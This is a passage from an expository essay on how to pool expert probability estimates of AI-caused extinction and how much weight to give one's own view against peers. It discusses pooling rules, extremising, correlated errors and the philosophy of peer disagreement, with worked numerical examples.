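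Dietrich and List conclude that averaging probabilities can be a fair way to represent a group but isn't justified as a way to find the truth. For that, they prefer geometric rules when people have the same information and multiplicative ones when each person has private information.

With any of these rules, pooling the steps of an argument can give a different result from pooling the totals. Erin's five steps multiplied to 15% and Frank's to 0.14%. The mean of their totals is between 7 and 8%, but multiplying their mean answers at each step gives only 2.7%. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, consider pooling the basic claims first and deriving the rest from them. That makes sense if Erin knows more about some steps and Frank about others. Pooling the totals is better if one of them has the better overall picture and the other is wrong throughout, because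 the step-by-step method mixes their answers into a view that neither holds.

### Where the estimates come from

The right rule for combining estimates depends on how people arrived at them. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out when each of several rules gives the correct answer. For reports of 30% and 80%, averaging the probabilities gives 55%, taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 57%, and multiplying the odds gives 63%. Averaging the probabilities is correct if one of the two sources applies and nobody knows which. Multiplying the odds is correct if both people started from 50%, each saw separate evidence, and both reasoned well.

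If they started from another probability π, the formula becomes

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) ÷ π

Without the last part, the starting point would count twice, which can change whether the combined estimate is above or below the experts' own estimates. Suppose two experts each see separate evidence and end at 25%. If both began at 50%, each found evidence against the claim, and the combined estimate should be 10%. If both began at 10%, each found evidence for it, and the combined estimate should be 50%.

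Extremising has the same weakness. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) recommends pushing the pooled figure away from the starting point, which need not be 50%. If *m* is the average log odds and *b* the log odds of the starting point, the result is b + a × (m − b). For the five experts, with *a* at 1.73, a starting point of 50% gives 1.3%, while a starting point of 1% gives 27%. Extremising estimates of AI risk therefore requires taking a side on the starting point. The concerned forecasters and sceptics in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about this, since each side thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

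People also disagree about whether a very low estimate deserves extra influence. Supporters of extra influence say that nobody careful would give one in a million without a strong reason, so the rule for combining estimates should respond to it. *Average probabilities, not log odds* counters with an example in which two experts predict 20 coin tosses. One gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second expert is claiming special knowledge, even though 10% is the less extreme number.

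Readers of the post added two examples that point in opposite directions. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and the tenth person says 1 in 10, so the mean is about 1 in 100, which is absurdly high. In the second, the ten estimates are the same, but the tenth person is right. The question is whether you will catch a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people see a long sequence and say 1 in 100 million, while the tenth looks it up, finds it in every variant of the Covid-19 virus, and says 1 in 10.

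Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million may have found a flaw in the whole argument that it could happen, or may have barely looked at the argument and assumed the world will go on as usual. An estimate of 90% is just as ambiguous. Readers need to know the reasons behind the estimates to tell which should count for more.

In principle, a reader could skip these rules and treat every expert's estimate as evidence. She would ask how likely those estimates were if the danger was high and if it was low, then update her own view. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2023) show that geometric pooling can match this method when everyone shares a prior, while averaging probabilities can't, except in trivial cases. But Dietrich and List note that it's unclear where anyone would get all the probabilities the method requires.

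### Tests on questions with known answers

Forecasting data can show which rule works best on questions that resolve quickly. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) had over 1,300 experts predict 69 geopolitical events. Their extremised average of log odds beat several widely used rules.

Sevilla compared rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The table converts his scores into the typical (geometric mean) probability that each rule gave to what happened, so higher is better.

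| Rule | All forecasts count equally | Newer forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 64.5% | 67.6% |
| Median | 65.8% | 68.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 66.4% | 69.1% |
| The same, extremised away from 50% | 67.5% | 70.4% |
| The same, extremised away from 36% | 68.6% | 71.2% |

The 36% is the share of these questions that turned out "yes", which forecasters could not have known exactly in advance. Always answering 36% would have scored 52.1%. Giving more weight to newer forecasts improved the mean's score by 3.1 points, while switching from the mean to the geometric mean of odds gained 1.9 points. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) also found that the median generally beat the mean in data from forecasting tournaments.

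Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give two reasons why extremising can help. First, if the best estimate is 99%, a careless forecaster can miss by at most one point upwards but by many points downwards, so errors pull the mean towards 50%. Second, careful forecasters keep their forecasts closer to 50% because they know they lack information that others have. If ten people each say 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all ten reasons could be much more confident. Using the median or the geometric mean of odds avoids the first problem but not the second.

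These results are a weak guide to estimating the risk of extinction. The rules differ most when people give tiny probabilities, and a few hundred resolved questions provide little evidence about those. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also spent months exchanging arguments, so they had less reason to moderate their forecasts for lack of other people's information. Baron and colleagues have also found cases where the best power was below 1, presumably because people's forecasts were already too extreme.

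The power is hard to estimate even for ordinary questions. In the data on 69 geopolitical events, the best value was between about 1.2 and 3.9. Applied to the five experts' 7.4%, those two values give 5.1% and 0.005%. I think the tests are a modest reason to prefer the median or the geometric mean of odds over the mean, but not a reason to extremise anyone's estimate of extinction.

### How many separate opinions there are

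A thousand estimates are worth much less than they seem if the same mistake affects all of them. Let *r* be the average correlation between two people's errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. If errors are about equally large for everyone, averaging *n* estimates is as good as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

estimates with unrelated errors. This is the *effective number* of opinions.

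| People asked | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 59 | 59 | 8.7 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,489 | 1,489 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If *r* is 0.3, the Summit's 59 specialists count as about three people. If *r* is 0.1, the 1,489 AI researchers who answered the three extinction questions count as about ten. However many people a surveyor asks, the effective number can't go above 1 ÷ *r*. These values of *r* are assumptions, because measuring *r* would require many questions like this one with known answers, and there are none.

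Even a small correlation between people's errors makes a large survey much less precise. Suppose the researchers' average is 10%, and each person's error is typically about 2 in log odds. If the errors were unrelated, the typical range around the average would be 9.5% to 10.5%. If their correlation *r* is 0.1, the range is about 6% to 17%. The shared part of the error moves every answer in the same direction, so the spread of the answers doesn't reveal it. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) distinguish bias, noise and information when they study how pooling helps. Averaging over more people reduces noise, but not a bias they all share.

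Choice of profession is one source of shared error. It raises the average estimate among risk specialists, and it may lower the average among people who build AI, if those who find the risk large avoid that work. In the earlier invented population (800 people at 1%, 150 at 10% and 50 at 40%), the mean was 4.3% among everyone and 22% among the risk specialists. Suppose that half of the people at 1% would be willing to build AI, but only 40% of those at 10% and 10% of those at 40%. The 465 people willing to do so would have a mean estimate of 2.6%.

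In this example, both groups misrepresent the population, and the specialists are further off. With other numbers, the builders could be further off. Real builders aren't all calm either, since some join AI companies because they are worried and want to make the technology safer. Surveying more people from either profession would give a more precise figure for that profession but wouldn't remove the effect of who joined it.

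Colleagues also read the same essays, hear the same objections and learn which opinions sound sensible. That may partly explain why MIRI's staff gave much higher answers than OpenAI's in Bensinger's survey, though selection could also explain some of the gap. Either way, you learn less from a tenth person in the same office than from the first person in a different one.

Neyman and Roughgarden show that the best amount of extremising depends on how much the experts' information overlaps. If experts have exactly the same information, it is best not to extremise at all, and if their information is independent, it is best to extremise a lot. No single amount works well in both cases. But if each extra expert adds less than the one before, some improvement in accuracy is guaranteed even when the overlap is unknown. With five experts, averaging achieves at least 34% of the improvement that a person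 with all five experts' information could achieve, Neyman and Roughgarden's extremised average achieves at least 41%, and trusting one expert at random achieves at least 20%.

Pooling estimates can fail because some information is useful only in combination. Suppose two people each see one of two tossed coins, and the question is whether the coins match. Each person says 50%, so any pooling rule will also give 50%. If they tell each other what they saw, they will know the answer. An expert on how training shapes an AI's goals and an expert on biological weapons could be in a similar position, and they would do better to talk than to have their numbers averaged.

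### When one expert follows another

Suppose Karl concludes that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, and Lena reads his work and agrees. Philosophers disagree about whether her agreement is further evidence for his conclusion. Goldman argues that it adds nothing if she would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. By the same reasoning, a thousand disciples who believe everything a guru says add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

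Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, replies that relying on someone rarely means following them blindly. Lena may have chosen Karl for good reasons, checked parts of his argument and watched for signs that he was wrong. If so, her agreement can add some evidence even though she got the belief from him.

Numbers make the two views easier to compare. Suppose Lena would agree with Karl 90% of the time if he were right and 60% of the time if he were wrong. Her agreement should then multiply the odds that he is right by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. If she would agree 90% of the time in both cases, the ratio is 1 and her agreement leaves the odds unchanged, as Goldman concludes. Now suppose someone else studied the question alone, and would reach Karl's conclusion 70% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. That person's agreement would multiply the odds by 3.5.

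Ten followers like Lena would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, if each checked Karl's work separately. But if they all checked the same easy parts and would miss the same flaw in a hard part, their agreement would be little stronger evidence than one follower's. Lackey seems right that a follower's agreement can be evidence, but Goldman's warning still applies when there are many followers.

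The best sign that followers think for themselves is that they sometimes disagree with the leader. Many people learned the arguments about AI risk from Yudkowsky, but the Summit's median estimate was 25%, far below his near certainty. They evidently didn't just copy his number, though they may have copied his view of which dangers matter. The same test applies to researchers who dismiss the risk because LeCun does. A researcher who accepts his doubts about one argument but rejects his doubts about another provides more evidence than one who repeats both.

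### Combining groups

Putting everyone on one list would let the largest survey decide the answer. If the 59 specialists and the 1,489 researchers had answered the same question, the median of the combined list would almost certainly have stayed at the researchers' 10%. It is better to summarise each group first and then combine the summaries, with weights that reflect how much each group knows and how far its members' errors overlap. With weights that add up to 1, the formula is

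pooled log odds = w₁ × (log odds of group 1) + w₂ × (log odds of group 2) + …

The groups also need to have answered the same question. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI specialists' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Equal weights give a pooled figure of 1.1%. Giving the specialists three quarters of the weight raises it to 1.8%, and giving the superforecasters three quarters lowers it to 0.6%. The pooled figure therefore changes by a factor of three across these weights.

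The choice of rule matters more when the groups are further apart. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration ended with a median of 20%, and the sceptics with 0.12%. The mean of these medians is 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. Neither rule is neutral between the groups, because the first result falls within the range of the concerned group's answers and the second within the sceptics' range.

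The mean, 10%, makes sense if one camp is roughly right and the other badly wrong, with no way to tell which. The 1.7% figure makes sense if both camps looked at the same evidence and made random errors in opposite directions. But random errors don't explain the disagreement well, because it seems to come largely from different starting points and different trust in abstract argument. That favours the mean, but only for someone who thinks the two camps are equally likely to be right.

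### When to give a range

A single figure is useful if all the reasonable ways of combining and weighting the estimates give roughly the same result. In the 2026 panel, the experts' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 5% and the superforecasters' was 2.4%. The mean of these two medians is 3.7%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 3.5%, so reporting "between 3 and 4%" would lose little information, as long as nobody takes that range for a margin of error.

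When the rules give different answers, it is more honest to report a range. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the subject for philosophers, covers methods that use *imprecise probabilities*, which represent an opinion by a set of probabilities instead of one. The simplest range runs from the lowest estimate to the highest, but for the five experts that is 0.1% to 90%, and adding another expert with an extreme view could widen it further. The range of the middle half of answers, which the Summit's organisers reported as 14% to 50%, is less sensitive to extreme views but describes only how much people disagree. A third option is to report the range of results from the defensible rules, which is 1.7% to 10% for the two camps in the adversarial collaboration.

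A range doesn't always settle what to do. In the invented example of Ivan and Julia, the testing programme was worth its cost if the risk was above 1%, and the pause was worth its cost if the risk was above 10%. A minister with a range of 1.7% to 10% can fund the testing programme whichever rule she prefers for combining the estimates. But the top of her range only equals the threshold for the pause, so she would have to defend her choice of rule and weights, as well as her estimates of what a pause would cost and achieve.

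## Deciding how much weight your own view gets

A minister with no opinion on AI risk can act on a pooled figure, but most people who read about the subject have an opinion and need to know how far to move it when experts disagree with them. Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler version of this problem, a disagreement between just two people.

### The argument for meeting in the middle

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) describes five friends who split a restaurant bill. They can all see the total, and they agree to add a 20% tip and divide by five. One diner works out in his head that each person owes $43. His friend, who is just as sure of her arithmetic, gets $45. The two have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is tired, and neither has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks the diner should now treat $43 and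 $45 as about equally likely.

The argument has four steps:

1. The friend is an *epistemic peer*. Before they disagreed, the diner thought she was as likely as he was to be right.
2. He must judge her reliability without using the reasoning they disagree about. This is the *independence premise*.
3. Without that reasoning, he has no grounds for thinking that she made the mistake and he didn't.
4. He should therefore give her answer as much weight as his own. This is the *equal weight view*.

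Without the independence premise, the diner could argue that because his share is $43 and his friend says $45, she must have made a mistake. An unworried reader could likewise argue that because AI won't kill everyone and Geoffrey Hinton thinks it might, Hinton must be a poor judge. Anyone could use this argument to dismiss any number of experts.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, supports the equal weight view with an example about a horse race. Two friends who are equally good at judging close finishes disagree about which horse won. Suppose one friend could reasonably be 70% sure that she was right whenever they disagreed. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right about 70 times and would conclude that she was the better judge, without anyone having checked the results. Elga thinks this is absurd and concludes that the friend should be only 50% sure each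 time.

The same reasoning applies to probabilities. Christensen imagines two meteorologists with equally good records who study the same data. One gives a 55% chance of rain and the other 45%, and he thinks each should move towards the other. He uses a second example to answer the objection that the two figures could both be reasonable, so each person may keep their own. Two doctors disagree about a patient. One is 65% confident in a theory that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other is 35% confident. If the first doctor accepts that the evidence supports her colleague's figure just as well as hers, she can hardly justify putting the patient through the treatment because of her own figure.

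The equal weight view sometimes lets you stay confident instead of splitting the difference. In one of Elga's cases, a diner thinks his share of a modest dinner is $28 and his friend says $280. He can stay confident because he would have expected in advance that an answer he found absurd was probably wrong. But if she finds his answer just as absurd, and each of them has lost about half of such arguments before, he no longer has that reason. People who are nearly certain that AI will kill everyone and people who put the chance near zero often find each other's answers absurd, so neither side can stay confident just because the other's answer seems absurd.

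Perfect peers are also rare. *Epistemic modesty* (2017) starts from the case of a peer who is as intelligent, rational and well informed as you and shares your basic assumptions. Experts on AI risk start from very different assumptions, so hardly any two of them are peers in this sense.

### Reasons to move less

On the equal weight view, once two peers have compared answers, the evidence they started from no longer affects what they should believe. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, thinks this is a mistake. He imagines two people with the same evidence, one 80% confident in a claim and the other 20%. The evidence supports 20%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly agrees that the person at 80% should come down a long way and that the person at 20% should go up a little. But he finds it implausible that they should move equally far when only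 one of them misread the evidence.

In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 30%, but two people misread it and estimate 70% and 90%. They average their estimates to 80%, which the equal weight view counts as reasonable. Kelly thinks reasonable belief can't be that easy to reach. If it were, two people who were both far too frightened of AI, or both far too calm, could make their views reasonable by comparing notes.

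Kelly also compares opinions with litmus paper. A good forecaster's opinion is evidence of rain, just as red litmus paper is evidence of acid, because each is a reliable sign. He therefore sees no reason to count opinions and ignore all the other evidence.

Kelly also rejects the opposite extreme, that whoever reasoned correctly may ignore the other person's disagreement. He describes a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time. Each examines it carefully and declares it unsound. They are all wrong, but she would be unreasonable to stay practically certain that the proof is sound. If their combined disagreement should lower her confidence, the first colleague's should already have lowered it slightly.

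Kelly holds the *total evidence view*, which counts both the original evidence and other people's opinions. In the first case, the person who correctly read the evidence as supporting 20% should end up between 20% and 50%. Kelly gives no formula, because the answer depends on how strong the original evidence is and how many peers have given an opinion. With enough peers, their opinions outweigh nearly everything else.

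Kelly's view seems right as an account of what is reasonable, but it is hard to use as advice. Both people in Kelly's case believe they read the evidence correctly, so each will think the other should move more. The view is more helpful for comparing subjects. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, but nobody can check an argument about superintelligence that way. Many informed people have considered the evidence about AI catastrophe, so Kelly's reasoning suggests that their opinions should count for a lot. But they should count for less than the same number of independent opinions, because so many of these people influenced each other.

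Elga thinks the equal weight view applies less often than it seems to. He imagines Ann and Beth, who have opposite political outlooks and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also argued about whether humans have souls and what rights people have, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of it. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it. If Ann also set aside her reasoning about all the related questions, she would have no basis for judging Beth. She therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer, and needn't give Beth's view as much weight as her own.

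People who disagree about AI catastrophe often disagree about related matters, such as how far to trust abstract arguments and how competent governments are. Elga's point could therefore let each camp count only its allies as peers. He accepts that people will mostly defer to those who think as they do, but says his view still requires far more deference than most people show.

The two camps on AI risk are closer together than Ann and Beth are. In the eight-week adversarial collaboration, both expected AI to overtake human thinking this century, and they could list each other's best arguments. They have also answered many of the same short-run questions, so a reader can compare their accuracy without first deciding who is right about extinction.

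A different objection is that the equal weight view undermines itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that not everyone believes it. A philosopher who is 90% sure of the view and meets a peer who gives it 10% should drop to 50% by her own rule. Christensen admitted to this problem in an interview with 3:16 AM. He said he would be more confident in the view if all excellent epistemologists agreed with him, but suspected he was still a bit more confident than it allows.

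Bogardus (2009) defends the equal weight view by distinguishing what people know from reports from what they know by direct acquaintance, and argues that this also answers the objection that the view defeats itself. Even if that works for philosophers, it won't help anyone resist experts on AI risk, since nobody is directly acquainted with a superintelligence. The self-defeat objection is a good reason not to be certain of the exact rule for weighing a peer's opinion, but someone who is unsure whether a peer deserves half the weight or a quarter still has to move toward the peer's view.

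### Novices, researchers and specialists

What each view implies depends on how much the reader knows.

| View | Novice | AI researcher | AI risk specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | Counts for less than any single expert | Counts as one researcher among many on how AI systems learn, but as a novice on viruses or governments | Counts as one expert among many, some of whom are sceptics |
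| Total evidence | Must rely mostly on opinions, because she can check little of the evidence | Can stay closer to her own view on technical results she has checked | Can give some extra weight to arguments she has tested, but other specialists have tested them too |
| Correct reasoners may stand firm | May stand firm if she is right, but has little way of knowing | May stand firm on a technical step if she has read the evidence correctly | May stand firm if she is right, as may her opponents if they are |
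| Elga's exception for tangled disputes | Rarely applies, because she has few settled views on related questions | Applies to some of her disputes with risk specialists | Applies most often, so she is the most tempted to count only allies as peers |

A novice who has read Nate Soares and agrees with him has added little to what Soares already thought, so her view deserves very little weight of its own. An AI researcher should give her own view extra weight only on the steps she knows about. In the invented example of Erin and Frank, she could replace their answers on whether training produces harmful goals, but she should keep their answers about governments. A specialist has a reason to favour her own view, because she knows the arguments better than most superforecasters do. But she can't also claim to be more accurate on short-run questions, since specialists and superforecasters did about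 equally well overall in the tournament.

### Epistemic modesty and its critics

Some people apply the equal weight view to almost everything they believe. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that your own conviction should count for no more than that of one other peer, and that in nearly all cases your beliefs should therefore depend on what your peers and superiors believe.

In his main example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good judges and have shared all their arguments. Oliver hasn't seen the tree but knows all this, so his best guess is 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too. Adam's 80% already takes the shape of the leaves into account, so if he went above 60% because of the leaves, he would be counting them twice.

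A novice who disagrees with an expert should move more than halfway toward the expert's view. Lewis compares the novice to a person with a sundial who meets someone with an atomic clock. The sundial adds no information once you know the time on the clock.

His practical rule is to find the people most likely to know the answer, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. He thinks a few months of study don't change this. If you heard that someone else had studied economics for a few months and sided with one school, you would hardly change your view of which school was right, and your own few months of study should count for no more.

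The rule can leave a person with very little guidance. In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a doctoral researcher who studies whether the dangers are real gives a 5 to 95% chance that AI will match or surpass humans at tasks such as research and long-term planning within 10 to 40 years. If it does, the researcher puts the chance of a permanent catastrophe between 0.1% and 95%. The researcher worries that people who fear AI are more likely to become safety researchers, while many other experts argue against a position they haven't carefully considered.

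The same essay also describes how looking for concessions can help narrow the range. Experts who admit a point that hurts their own case are probably not doing so out of loyalty to their side. The researcher found that many sceptics accept much of what worried people claim, and gave higher upper limits partly for that reason.

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacks modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). In its first chapter, *Inadequacy and modesty*, he discusses economics bloggers who thought the Bank of Japan was making a serious mistake. A modest person would look for reasons the bank might know better, such as Japan's ageing population or large public debt. Yudkowsky recommends spending most of your time on the question itself. When you do consider how reliable you and the authorities are, he recommends judging both by the same standards.

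In a later chapter, Yudkowsky argues that modesty depends on a bad rule. It requires people to put themselves in a very broad class, such as people who think they reason well, and to assume they are no more reliable than its average member. If people are dreaming a third of the times they believe they are awake, then by this rule you should think there is a one-in-three chance that you are dreaming now. But people who are awake have better evidence than that. He thinks someone who has studied common reasoning errors and practised avoiding them also has evidence they shouldn't ignore.

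Yudkowsky once asked a defender of epistemic modesty why he didn't believe in God, given that most people do. The man answered "just no". Yudkowsky took this to show that even modest people use their own judgement to decide when to defer.

Lewis gives a more careful answer, putting the probability that God exists at about 10%. He mostly discounts the large number of believers because they didn't form their beliefs independently. He also discounts the support of philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to enter that field. This is consistent with his rule but takes a lot of judgement. Lewis concedes that in such cases modesty begins to look like judging the question for yourself, and works less well. AI risk is such a case, because a reader has to decide which experts to count, how much they copied each other, and how their choice of career affects their answers.

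Yudkowsky isn't against all deference either. He and a colleague, Anna Salamon, once disagreed about how to teach people to ignore money and effort they have already spent. She wanted to improvise a lesson and see what happened, while he wanted to write a careful script. She understood his reasons and still disagreed, but he judged that he was more likely to be right and wrote the script. It took about two months and failed miserably. After that, he became much more hesitant to disagree with her.

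Several replies accept part of his case. *Book review* (2017) says that people who claim to see failures in major institutions should have decent evidence that they are above average. *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* agrees that we should ask, case by case, why experts might have missed a good idea, but its author had never encountered the extreme modesty that Yudkowsky attacks. Yudkowsky himself warns, in *Living in an inadequate world*, that a sloppy thinker will see inadequate experts everywhere.

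Lewis doubts that even good contrarians know when to trust themselves. Like venture capitalists, he says, they make bold guesses that are right more often than chance would predict but still wrong more often than not. He therefore thinks a good contrarian's objection should make people less confident in a consensus, but should not lead them to adopt the contrarian's view.

For most readers, the two positions have similar consequences for AI risk, because neither supports ignoring the experts or makes deference automatic. Yudkowsky would let people trust themselves over others when they have evidence of doing better, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinction. Lewis would have readers defer to the best available experts, but readers must rely heavily on their own judgement to decide who those experts are.

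### Counting one opinion twice

Deference can also distort the expert opinion that others rely on. In Lewis's example, Adam stays at 80% while Beatrice takes his view into account and moves from 40% to 60%. Charlie, whose own view is 40%, averages it with their 80% and 60% and also arrives at 60%. If Beatrice had told him her original 40%, he would have arrived at 53%. Her 60% was partly Adam's opinion, so Charlie counted Adam one and a half times.

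The distortion grows in a larger crowd. A comment on the forum version of *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes people who guess a cow's weight one after another. Each person combines their own observation with the crowd's average so far. In the commenter's unpublished simulations, more deference made the crowd approach the true weight more slowly. Deference slows the crowd because it gives early observations more weight. If everyone gives 80% of the weight to the crowd's average, the first person's observation still accounts for 67% of the average after ten guesses, compared with 10% without deference. The first people to estimate the risk from AI may have had a similar influence on later estimates.

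People can avoid this by giving two figures, an independent impression and an all-things-considered view. *Independent impressions* explains that the first can take account of other people's reasons, but not of the mere fact that they hold their opinions. If one of Hinton's arguments convinces a reader, its effect on her estimate belongs in her independent impression. If she raises her estimate only because Hinton is worried, the change belongs in her all-things-considered view. According to *Independent impression*, several people arrived at this distinction separately. Lewis calls the two figures "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

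People should usually share their independent impression but act on their all-things-considered view, like the hiker with her coat. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own unorthodox theories but thinks that if he were in charge of policy, he should follow the consensus. Keeping the two views separate also answers the worry that modest people will stop thinking for themselves. Someone has to look for mistakes in the consensus, and a person can do that while accepting that it is probably right.

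A comment on *Ingroup deference* warns that acting on averaged beliefs can lead to mistakes. Suppose you think a plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100. Averaging the chances and the earnings separately gives a 50% chance of $550, which is worth $275. But the plan is worth $900 if you are right and $10 if the experts are, so with equal weights it is worth $455. Likewise, someone deciding on an AI safety measure should calculate its value under each person's full set of beliefs before averaging.

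### A procedure, with two readers

A reader can combine her own view with the experts' in five steps:

1. Fix the outcome, the period and any conditions.
2. Write down an independent impression, with the main reasons for it.
3. Choose a group of experts without looking at their answers, and pool their estimates of the same question.
4. Choose a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, for your own view before working out the result.
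5. Combine the two figures, and keep a record of both.

The formula for the last step is

new log odds = w × (own log odds) + (1 − w) × (group's log odds)

Two invented readers, Nina and Omar, compare their views with the five invented experts' estimate of 7.4% (−2.53 in log odds), pooled using the geometric mean of odds. Nina, who is alarmed, starts at 40% (−0.41), and Omar, who is unworried, starts at 0.5% (−5.29).

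If Nina gives her own view one-fifth of the weight, her new log odds are 0.2 × (−0.41) + 0.8 × (−2.53), or about −2.10. That corresponds to odds of 0.122 and a probability of 0.122 ÷ 1.122, or 10.9%. For Omar, the same calculation gives log odds of −3.08 and a probability of 4.4%.

| Reader | Own view | With one-fifth weight on own view | With half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 40% | 10.9% | 18.8% |
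| Omar | 0.5% | 4.4% | 2.0% |

When Nina and Omar each give their own view one-fifth weight, Nina's estimate falls by 29 percentage points and Omar's rises by only 4. But in log odds Omar's estimate moves further, by 2.2 compared with 1.7 for Nina's. Her estimate was 80 times his at the start and is now about two and a half times his.

The change could affect what they support. In the earlier example of Ivan and Julia, a testing programme was worthwhile if the risk was above 1%, and a pause if it was above 10%. Omar's own 0.5% would lead him to oppose both measures, but at either 4.4% or 2.0% he should support the testing. Nina should support both measures with either weight, though 10.9% is only just above the threshold for the pause. If she gave her own view one-tenth of the weight, her estimate would be 9.0% and she should oppose the pause.

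The weight itself can come from a formula. Let *n* be the effective number of experts, and let *e* be the size of the reader's typical error divided by that of a typical expert, both in log odds. If the reader's errors are unrelated to the experts' and neither leans consistently one way, the most accurate weight is

w = 1 ÷ (1 + n × e²)

If the correlation between the five experts' errors is 0.1, they count as about 3.6 independent experts. A reader who is as accurate as one of them should give her own view a weight of 0.22. For a weight of 0.5, her typical error would have to be about half an expert's. If it is twice an expert's, the weight falls to 0.065, which would bring Nina's estimate to 8.4% and Omar's to 6.3%.

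Nobody can measure *e* for extinction, so the formula is mainly useful for showing what a chosen weight implies. Someone who gives her own view half the weight and these five experts the other half is claiming to be about twice as accurate as each of them. A reader who learned about AI risk from the same essays as the experts should give her own view less weight than the formula does, because her errors probably resemble theirs.

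How the reader pools the experts' estimates can matter more than the weight. The mean of the five estimates was 25.2%. If Nina and Omar used that instead of 7.4%, one-fifth weight would bring Nina to 27.9% and Omar to 12.7%, and Omar would also have reason to support the pause. Both readers should repeat the calculation with each pooling rule they can defend.

### What earns extra weight

Three things can justify giving your own view more weight:

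- **Evidence the experts lack.** An employee who has seen unpublished test results may know something that outside experts don't. Lewis recommends asking what the experts would believe if they had the evidence too, while allowing for the fact that people usually overrate their own discoveries. If possible, publish it and see how far the experts move. If they hardly move, it was probably weaker than it seemed.
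- **An error you can locate.** Suppose a reader notices that Frank estimated the chance that governments fail to prevent a catastrophe without assuming that the earlier steps had happened. If correcting this raises his answer from 20% to 40%, his total rises from 0.14% to 0.29%. The reader should use the corrected figure, but finding one mistake doesn't make her a better judge of everything else.
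- **A good record.** The record should consist of scored forecasts, preferably about AI, and include the failures. It supports more weight on short-run questions about AI progress than on extinction.

An objection that every expert already knows doesn't count as a located error. Lewis gives the example of a student who learns in an introductory economics class that minimum wages must destroy jobs, then finds that economists are divided. The economists know the argument too, so they probably know something the student doesn't. The same applies to anyone who thinks that "we can just switch it off" or "we can't control anything smarter than us" settles the question of AI risk.

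Confidence by itself doesn't justify extra weight either. In the restaurant, both diners were equally sure of their answers. Confidence is useful evidence only if a person has been right more often when they felt more certain. Having read a lot on one side is also a poor reason, because it can make a person more certain without making them more accurate.

Finding fault with the experts doesn't show that a reader's own view is more reliable. Lewis thinks the question to ask is "How are you better?" An unworried reader may be right that AI risk specialists depend on worried donors, and an alarmed reader may be right that company staff own shares. But the experts may still know more than the reader, who may also be biased. Even if one group is hopelessly biased, the reader should look for a better group before relying on themselves.

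### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to choose experts by their conclusions. Omar might count only superforecasters because they have a record of accurate forecasts, and Nina might count only risk specialists because they have studied the question. Both have respectable reasons, but each would end up with a group closer to the view they already held. A good check is to ask whether you would have chosen the same group if its answer had been the opposite.

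A related mistake is to defer only in one direction. Nina might raise her estimate when she hears that Geoffrey Irving gives a 50% chance that everyone dies, but dismiss the superforecasters' 0.38% as ignorance. Omar might do the reverse. Anyone who counts an expert's high estimate as evidence should also count a low estimate from an equally qualified expert.

People also adjust their estimates more than once for the same evidence. Suppose Omar gives his own view one-fifth of the weight and moves from 0.5% to 4.4%. A week later he reads a newspaper article about the same five experts, repeats the calculation from 4.4% and arrives at 6.7%. His original view now has only 4% of the weight (one-fifth of one-fifth), although he has learned nothing new. If he instead starts each calculation from the independent impression he wrote down, 0.5%, he will get 4.4% however many articles he reads about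 those experts.
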